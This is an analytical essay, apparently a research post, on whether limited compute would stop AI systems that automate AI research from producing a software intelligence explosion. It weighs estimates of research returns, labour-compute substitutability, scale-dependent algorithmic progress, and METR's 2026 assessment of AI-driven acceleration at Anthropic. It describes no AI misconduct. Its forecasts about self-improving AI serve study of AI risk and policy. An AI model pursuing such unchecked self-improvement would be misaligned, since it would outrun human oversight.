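Both sides start from the returns to research effort, which measure how much software improves when research inputs double. Returns of 1 mean the software becomes twice as good, and returns of 2 mean it becomes four times as good. If AI systems do all the research and nothing else holds them back, returns above 1 make progress accelerate. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that returns of this size, if they lasted, would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

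These estimates come from years when people and chips were both increasing. If the supply of chips is fixed, only labour grows. Ho and Whitfill assume that each input contributes to research in proportion to its share of spending, and guess that compute accounts for about two thirds. Labour's share is then one third, so the returns fall to a third of their earlier size, or roughly 0.4 to 0.6. AI would keep improving AI with no upper limit, but more and more slowly.

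Eth and Davidson start with a higher estimate of the returns, about 1 to 4, because they count new capabilities and methods that improve models after training, as well as savings in compute. For constant hardware they lower this to between 0.5 and 2, by judgement rather than calculation. Dividing their original range by three would give 0.3 to 1.3, so an explosion would still be possible near the top of it. The disagreement is more about how much of AI progress the usual measures miss than about whether compute matters.

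Davidson's odds reflect this uncertainty. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that a software intelligence explosion will happen despite compute bottlenecks, defining one as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) in less than a year and without more hardware. Later in 2025, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden also held compute constant. They thought it about 60% likely that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten. The two forecasts roughly agree. If effective compute grows about tenfold in a normal year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 100,000-fold increase is five years of progress, and the second forecast's odds for five years should fall between 20% and 60%. Both forecasts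 are informed guesses, and their agreement is unsurprising because Davidson worked on both.

There had been little progress on this question by September 2026. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, call the evidence on compute "mixed". They write that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. It is unclear whether experiments do need this, and AI researchers might find better ways to extrapolate from small runs.

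### Ten times the researchers or ten times the chips

A laboratory's choice between ten times as many researchers and ten times as many chips for experiments would show only which input adds more at the present mix. Choosing the chips would not prove that compute is the bottleneck. With equal weights in the production function, the two options are worth the same at any σ. If σ is 1 and compute has two thirds of the weight, the chips make research 4.6 times as fast and the researchers only 2.2 times, so the laboratory should take the chips, although there is no ceiling on what more researchers could achieve.

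σ depends on how much the extra researchers achieve without extra chips. The figures below assume equal weights and a present pace of 1. Multiplying both inputs by ten would give a pace of 10 in every row.

| σ | Pace with ten times the researchers | Pace with a tenth of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 0.46 |

Chan and colleagues write that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or slower, and they use this to argue that large speed-ups are plausible. But in the formula, for given weights, the greater the slowdown from losing researchers, the less a laboratory gains by adding them, because both effects depend on how much research needs labour and compute together. A dramatic slowdown would be evidence for a software intelligence explosion only if it happened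 because labour has much more weight than compute.

The effect of the chips also depends on how the laboratory uses them. If it used them to make both its models and its experiments ten times as large, it could run no more frontier-scale experiments than before. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, its search for better algorithms would then go no faster, although its models would still improve because they were bigger.

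### A trial that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and historical statistics, and should next run experiments on research itself. One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they innovate. Random assignment can separate the effect of compute from everything else that grew alongside it, which historical data cannot do. They also suggest testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. If most do, compute is less of a bottleneck than the frontier version implies.

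To estimate σ, a laboratory would have to vary both compute and labour, giving some teams more researchers, some more chips and some both. A trial that varied only compute would show just how much chips add. If extra researchers achieved little by themselves but a lot with extra chips, the two would be complements. Such a trial is much easier to run with AI agents than with human researchers, because a laboratory can start a hundred copies of an agent about as easily as ten. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure σ.

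The results could still make chips look less important than they are, because a team with few chips may borrow what a team with many has discovered. A trial with ten or a hundred times the usual labour would also be weak evidence about the effect of a millionfold increase. Davidson finds the same problem of extrapolation in the estimates from manufacturing.

Better spending data would help in the meantime. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, data, experimental compute and inference compute, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports. These figures could replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute, but they could not show whether results from small runs hold at the frontier. Ho and Whitfill note that testing this requires enough compute for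 a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

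## Whether better algorithms can make up for scarce training compute

Once a laboratory has found a better training method, it still has to train a model with it. If training compute is scarce, the method may make up for some of the shortage, because it produces an equally good model with fewer operations. Researchers express this as effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute:

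effective compute = A × C.

C is the number of operations in the training run, and A is the number of operations an older reference method would need to do the work of one operation in that run. If the newer methods are three times as efficient as the reference, A is 3, and a run of 10²⁵ operations has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵.

If a model's capability depends only on the product of algorithmic efficiency (A) and training compute (C), doubling A has the same effect as doubling C, and a laboratory that cannot get more chips for training can still reach the same capability later by improving its algorithms. Suppose it is limited to 10²⁵ operations and wants the model that today's methods would produce with 10²⁷. Its algorithms have to become 100 times as efficient, which takes a little over four years if efficiency triples every year and about two and a half if it grows sixfold. This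 reasoning assumes that A can keep rising while C stays fixed.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers do not observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually estimate it as the part of capability growth that growth in training compute does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues point out that economists estimate productivity the same way.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli's summary, it found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many benchmarks into one score and estimated the gain at about six times a year.

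The 2024 study measured how well models predict text, which is what pretraining teaches them, whereas the other study used benchmark scores, which also reflect everything developers do after pretraining. One estimate is that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But these models also use much more compute to run, so part of the apparent saving is compute that developers have moved from training to inference. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models arrived. Developers also increased reinforcement learning and inference compute in the same few months, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better algorithms.

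Other methods give figures closer to three times a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5 times a year from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The 95% interval, from about 2 to 37, is too wide to rule out much. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 2024 study's halving time with a guess of about four times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about three times a year from the falling prices of open models. It notes that the three agree closely. This may be partly luck, since prices reflect the cost of running a model and the 2024 study measured the compute needed to train one.

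All these estimates come from years when training compute was also growing quickly. If that growth caused some of the efficiency gains, the estimates would be a poor guide to a period without it.

### Methods that save more at larger scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found good evidence that it was. They took the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 implied by the 2024 study and tried to rebuild it from individual inventions.

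The researchers took a small Transformer, swapped its components for older alternatives one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. The components included the optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers, and the way the network keeps track of word order. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the Transformer itself, they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, an older network design that reads text one piece at a time. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so some of them overlap. Including generous published estimates for inventions the researchers had not tested raised the total to 76, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

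Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformers improved faster as compute grew, so their advantage widened. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If both trends continue, an LSTM would need about 77 times as much at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared. But the gap between a modern Transformer and one built from older components barely changed with scale.

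They identified one other gain that depends on scale. A developer has to divide training compute between making the network larger and giving it more text. In 2020 a paper led by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, recommended putting relatively little of any extra compute into more text. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, a rule named after their model, Chinchilla. The two rules give similar results in small training runs, but the gap widens as runs get larger.

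Gundlach and colleagues estimate efficiency gains for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. At that size, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers made training 352 times as efficient, the Chinchilla rule multiplied efficiency by a further 3.7, and everything else they counted multiplied it by 2.6. Together, these gains made training about 3,360 times as efficient. The first two gains depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the total when measured logarithmically, which suits factors that multiply.

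This can look like steady invention. Suppose a method halves the compute needed for a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, and its advantage doubles each time the run gets ten times as large.

| Operations in the run | Operations the old method would need | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 8 times |
| 10²⁰ | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 32 times |
| 10²² | 1.28 × 10²⁴ | 128 times |

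The training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. At that rate, comparing each year's models with the old method would show algorithmic efficiency rising by 53% a year, although nobody had discovered anything since the first year, because the new method's advantage grows with compute. A laboratory limited to 10¹⁸ operations would keep the same eightfold advantage. A researcher who tried the new method only at 10¹⁶ operations would see a twofold advantage and might drop it for something that looked better in small runs.

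Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect in real designs. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a Transformer in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Such models gain about 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs as compute grows, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers from year to year. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless one knows which older method it is measured against.

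The study's main weakness is how far it extrapolates. Its largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and the trends have to hold for runs many thousands of times as large. A small error in the slope of either trend would cause a large error in the factor of 352. However, the two scale-dependent gains still make up most of the total if the difference between the slopes is a quarter larger or smaller. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale. The reconstruction falls short of the 2024 study's total by a factor of 6.5, and better training data is one possible explanation. It also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023.

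Forethought argues in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that the study by Gundlach and colleagues may understate the effect. The study assumes that mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Both find that the gain grows with compute, but they disagree on its size, since the second reports a larger gain from a smaller run.

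### What a freeze on training compute would leave

Using figures from an earlier version of the study, Forethought compares actual algorithmic progress since 2017 with what the same inventions would have achieved if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency rose about 21,400-fold as compute grew. With compute fixed, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. On these figures, freezing compute roughly halves the speed of algorithmic progress, and most of the remaining progress comes from one invention, the Transformer. A laboratory that froze its compute today would need another invention as important to keep up even that slower pace.

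Freezing the number of chips a laboratory has also restricts it a little less than freezing the size of its training runs. Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so a laboratory with a similar split could make one run up to ten times as large by pausing its experiments. It could do this only once, and it would stop looking for better methods in the meantime.

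Scale-dependence could count for or against a software intelligence explosion. The obvious reading is that progress on fixed chips would be slower than past rates suggest. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability is limited by the smaller of A (algorithms) and C (training compute), rather than being their product, A × C. If A is already larger, a sudden improvement in algorithms does nothing until training compute catches up, however many artificial researchers produced it.

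Forethought's other reading is that each scale of compute makes new methods worth finding. A laboratory that stops scaling at 10²⁶ operations, or at some much higher level, may have many methods left to discover that were useless at 10¹⁸. It could infer little about how many from the number found at smaller scales. This is a fair reason to distrust extrapolation from the past. But nobody has shown that many such methods exist, whereas Gundlach and colleagues have measured a gap that widens with scale, so the slower forecast is better supported on present evidence.

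### If compute growth slows

A slowdown in compute growth is more likely than a complete freeze, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate how it would affect AI progress. They assume that an AI model's time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. They also assume that algorithms improve only through experiments and that each improvement is harder to find than the last. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency eventually becomes a fixed multiple of that rate. So if the proportional growth rates of training and experimental compute both halve, those of algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon eventually halve too.

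Whitfill and colleagues checked the link between compute and time horizon using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods, so compute varies while algorithms barely do. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, each tenfold increase multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. The gains levelled off a little among the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive.

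They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, models can do tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the levelling-off among the largest models is real, the delays are longer still, and even the milestone for tasks that take a person a week is delayed by seven years instead of two.

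The model assumes that research labour does not limit algorithmic progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. It therefore shows how much slower growth in compute would hold back AI progress if compute is the bottleneck, but gives no evidence that it is. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. However, they assume that the number of researchers grows at the rate of OpenAI's hiring (1.6 times a year), and the number of artificial researchers could grow much faster. The slowdown in the forecast is also still to come. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times in a year.

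### What Anthropic and OpenAI published in late 2026

Some evidence from AI laboratories suggests that better algorithms may make up for scarce training compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with considerably fewer. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, an Anthropic co-founder has confirmed that these counts include reinforcement learning.

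These figures show that a laboratory could advance the frontier in 2026 without a training run above 10²⁶ operations, which seriously weakens the view that better models always need larger runs. But "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If smaller models were trained on larger models' answers, their own training compute would understate the total compute needed to produce them.

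The figures are also compatible with algorithmic savings that depend on scale. A run of 10²⁶ operations is nearly 8,000 times as large as the 2023 run for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the factor of 352. Anthropic may have found methods that work extremely well at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations but would save little at 10²². Anthropic is one of the few organisations that could test this, by training models at much smaller scales with its current methods and comparing them with models trained at those scales with older methods.

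The compute counted for a finished training run also excludes the experiments that made the run efficient. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, likewise argues that Anthropic has good reason to expand its research compute as AI makes its researchers more productive. A company can reduce the compute it needs for training by using more for experiments, in which case better algorithms have moved the shortage from training to experiments.

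In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

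Loss depends on A, C and the data, so a faster fall in loss does not show which of them improved. In *gw's Shortform*, a forum user, gw (2026), suggests that the sudden fall came after OpenAI solved a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years. It then applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using the larger stock of chips it had acquired meanwhile. If this is right, much of the fall is a delayed effect of compute. The explanation is only an outsider's reconstruction, but it fits the timing and requires no new process of self-improvement. Testing it would require each model's training compute as well as its loss.

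Loss also doesn't measure much of what developers have improved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's base models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all the progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning. Similarly, over a shorter period, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article.

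So neither company's figures separate the contribution of algorithms from that of compute. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) similarly thinks that METR's findings on Anthropic's recent progress leave open whether algorithms would improve much more slowly if training compute stopped growing.

### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

Effective compute treats making a model more capable and making it need less compute to run as interchangeable improvements. Tadepalli thinks this is a mistake when the model is used for research. The usual assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore requires both efficiency (research per unit of inference compute) and capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) to grow fast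 enough.

The return to research effort has to be above 1 for each of them. Tadepalli combines four published estimates to conclude that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these factors is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, so each doubling of research effort brings 1.07 doublings of efficiency, barely above the threshold.

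To measure capability, Tadepalli compares METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. If research tasks have lengths similar to those in the tests, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Because larger training runs caused part of the growth in time horizons, Tadepalli credits only 46% of that growth to software. This gives a return of 3.45, measured by how far automation raises the limit that human-only tasks place on research.

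Both estimates are very uncertain. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli says this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

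The result therefore depends heavily on which estimate of yearly efficiency gains is right. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the return on efficiency would be about 2.1. If it grows 2.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, the return would be about 0.86, and progress would slow down. If we count only their gains that do not depend on scale, a factor of 2.6 over eleven years, the return would be about 0.1. This calculation is rough because these rates describe training, while Tadepalli's model uses the efficiency of running models. The model also leaves out training compute, so we cannot use it to estimate how far a freeze would lower the return.

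Tadepalli calculates that, at his central estimate, lowering the return on efficiency by about 6% would prevent an explosion. But nobody owns algorithmic efficiency or can refuse to supply it. Forethought doubts that anyone could hold it back while training runs keep growing, because larger runs make better methods easier to notice. At today's scale, for example, even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. If most gains depend on scale, whoever limits the size of training runs also limits algorithmic progress, even without restricting research.

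## What laboratories' records of 2026 show

In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, Tom's Hardware reported. If a shortage of compute for experiments were already holding back AI research, Anthropic would be producing far more code than before but improving its models hardly any faster. Its models do seem to be improving faster, though it is less clear how much of the speedup is due to AI and how much to extra chips.

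### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

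METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

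When METR includes models from all developers, the figure falls to 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The result also depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The scores of internal models make that reading much harder to defend.

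METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

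*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the most important finding on bottlenecks, which is that METR found no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR is a careful evaluator and had good access, but outsiders cannot check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and, in METR's words, "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

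Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August the company published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

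Another possible explanation for the faster rise in Anthropic's scores doesn't involve help from AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, the user nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster in late 2025, so each company has sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's earlier acceleration, because the agents were not yet good enough. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. This explanation fits the public scores well, as well as METR's view that other factors contributed at the start. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI has since become the main cause.

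### How much faster the researchers would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what a doubling of total progress would imply about research labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The calculation starts from effective compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. To double the overall rate of progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before if they used to supply half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two thirds. Cotra settles on a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused all of the speed-up.

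Finding better algorithms takes experimental compute as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two inputs count equally and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 1. The pace of algorithmic progress is then the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute. If experimental compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

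With σ below 1, the same speed-up takes more labour. The figures below keep the equal weights.

| σ | Labour needed to double the pace of algorithmic progress | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.91 | 4.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.83 | 4.5 times | 12 times |
| 0.67 | 5.8 times | 42 times |
| 0.5 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

The answer hardly changes for σ between 1 and 0.83, so we cannot tell from Anthropic's record whether σ is 1 or somewhat lower. The difference matters because a σ of 0.83 implies a ceiling at 32 times the old pace, while a σ of 1 implies no ceiling. The equal-weights formula does rule out a σ of 0.5 or less if algorithms really improved at least twice as fast and experimental compute grew no faster than before. That would count against the frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate, which put σ near zero.

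But at σ = 0.5, progress is about three times as fast with ten times the labour and 1.8 times the experimental compute. A strong bottleneck is therefore compatible with everything METR found if Anthropic's experimental compute rose moderately above its old path.

Cotra thinks the speed-up to labour must by now exceed the range of 4 to 9. A laboratory that finds ideas faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so it needs ever more labour to keep to the new pace. Cotra guesses that the speed-up is now about tenfold, meaning that each researcher does everything, including reading and thinking, ten times as fast. Having ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would duplicate some work and have to coordinate.

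Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, and Cotra finds the agreement striking. But such reports have a poor record. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the way its questions were framed. The median answer in a survey that March was a fourfold gain. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt called a true fourfold speed-up of labour very unlikely. If Cotra's arithmetic is right, the speed-up exceeded fourfold within months.

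### The chips behind the extra experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. Tadepalli points out that research compute could still have grown faster, and that Anthropic had good reason to expand it once its researchers had more ideas to test.

Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company's research compute also grows K-fold, progress becomes K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that speed-up and compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, applies this split to METR's 80% share for AI. The result attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to compute and the remaining 20% to other causes.

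METR's interviews with staff give this some support. One said researchers can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Testing ten ideas at once requires enough chips for ten experiments. Another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic could get more compute at a steady price, but concedes that this is probably false. If each doubling of research compute made further compute about 2.5 times as expensive, Anthropic would buy so much less that the full 80% would be attributable to AI. Increasing compute in proportion to labour productivity also looks hard. If labour became ten times as productive, Anthropic would have had to multiply its research compute by ten, while Epoch AI puts the growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times a year. Anthropic could have moved chips from training or from serving customers, but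 hardly enough to close that gap. Compute's share is therefore probably smaller than 36%, though not negligible. The growth of Anthropic's research compute would settle this, but no published source gives it.

METR's finding about the coming year describes Anthropic with the supply of compute it expects. A company that can buy enough chips to end a shortage does not have a bottleneck, even if its researchers could do little without those extra chips. The finding gives much less information about what would happen if someone cut Anthropic's supply. Tadepalli thinks the role of compute strengthens the case for rules that restrict compute.

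### A doubled pace from a loop that cannot sustain itself

In September 2026, two months before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI contributed enough to research for progress to keep accelerating with outside inputs fixed. By their figures, this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by about 15%, but they found a gain of about 9%.

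This finding is compatible with METR's. METR estimated how fast Anthropic is progressing, while Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the pace would keep rising on its own. At 9% a point, research productivity doubles after eight points, which is less than the ten-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's version of the index.

A loop below the threshold can even double the pace permanently, as long as chips and staff keep growing. Let T be the total in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, d + c × r. If T is below 1 and outside inputs grow at a steady rate, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a level proportional to

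1 / (1 − T).

If d, the direct effect of past ideas on new ones, is 0.4 (an invented value), then without help from AI, T is 0.4 and the expression equals 1.67. If AI adds 0.3, T is 0.7 and the expression equals 3.33. Algorithms then improve twice as fast indefinitely, but the loop is still too weak to accelerate progress on a fixed supply.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop through AI has about 60% of the strength it needs, since 9 is 60% of 15. By the same formula, algorithmic progress would eventually be 2.5 times as fast as with no loop, whatever the value of d. That is the middle of Cotra's range of 2 to 3. The match is partly luck, because the formula describes the long run and Anthropic has had about a year, but both findings can easily be true.

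They do lead to different expectations. Cotra considers it a reasonable default that the acceleration will compound, in which case a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. On the September estimate, the faster pace would gradually fade if growth in chips and staff stopped. A year of scores is not enough to distinguish a new steady pace from the start of a steepening curve. The scores after the jump look roughly straight to nostalgebraist, but the data are sparse. Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop is getting stronger, so a later estimate might exceed 15%.

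### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has published more about the work its models do than about the compute they use. The best-known figure is an eightfold rise in code per engineer, which Anthropic says overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the real gain in productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, an eightfold rise in code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. This result barely depends on how easily coding can replace other research work, because researchers move their time towards whatever is most useful. It depends much more on the value of the extra code. If AI writes 1.8 times as many lines for the same function, Kwa's rough guess from an older experiment, the gain falls to about twofold. His central estimate is a 2.5-fold gain.

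With Greenblatt's exponents, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes research only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research takes a gain of about 3.5-fold. Both gains are well below the tenfold gain in labour that Cotra infers for the autumn. Kwa's estimate covers the second quarter and counts only coding, so the difference comes partly from real growth and partly from what each estimate counts. Even so, a fourfold gap within a few months suggests that one of the estimates is wrong.

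Kwa's calculation also gives some information about bottlenecks within research labour. If coding and the rest of a researcher's work were useful only in fixed proportions, someone who had spent half the week coding could at most double their output of useful code, because even with the whole week free they could only double their other work. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold. Unless most of that code was worthless, or people wrote it for enjoyment, coding and other research work are not strict complements. This elasticity is between two kinds of labour, though, and does not measure how well labour can replace compute.

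Claude has improved most on tasks that are easy to check automatically. In a recurring test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware notes that no auditor has checked these numbers and that Anthropic released them days after filing to go public.

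The safety problem on which Claude agents closed 97% of the gap belongs in the same group. Their $18,000 would buy at most 9,000 chip-hours at two dollars each, about a thousandth of the chip-hours needed for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. AI researchers can run hundreds of experiments this cheap, so the experiments are unlikely to reveal a shortage of chips. A shortage would have been visible with production-scale models, but the result did not carry over cleanly to them.

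### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete its researchers' actual tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied a lot with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

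The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. At two dollars a chip-hour, $2,400 would rent 50 accelerators for 24 hours. The number actually in use is lower, because list prices include a profit, but those accelerators are unavailable for experiments. OpenAI evidently thinks this much AI labour is currently worth more to a researcher than the experiments the same chips could run. A severe shortage of experimental compute therefore seems unlikely, unless researchers do not have to account for what they use.

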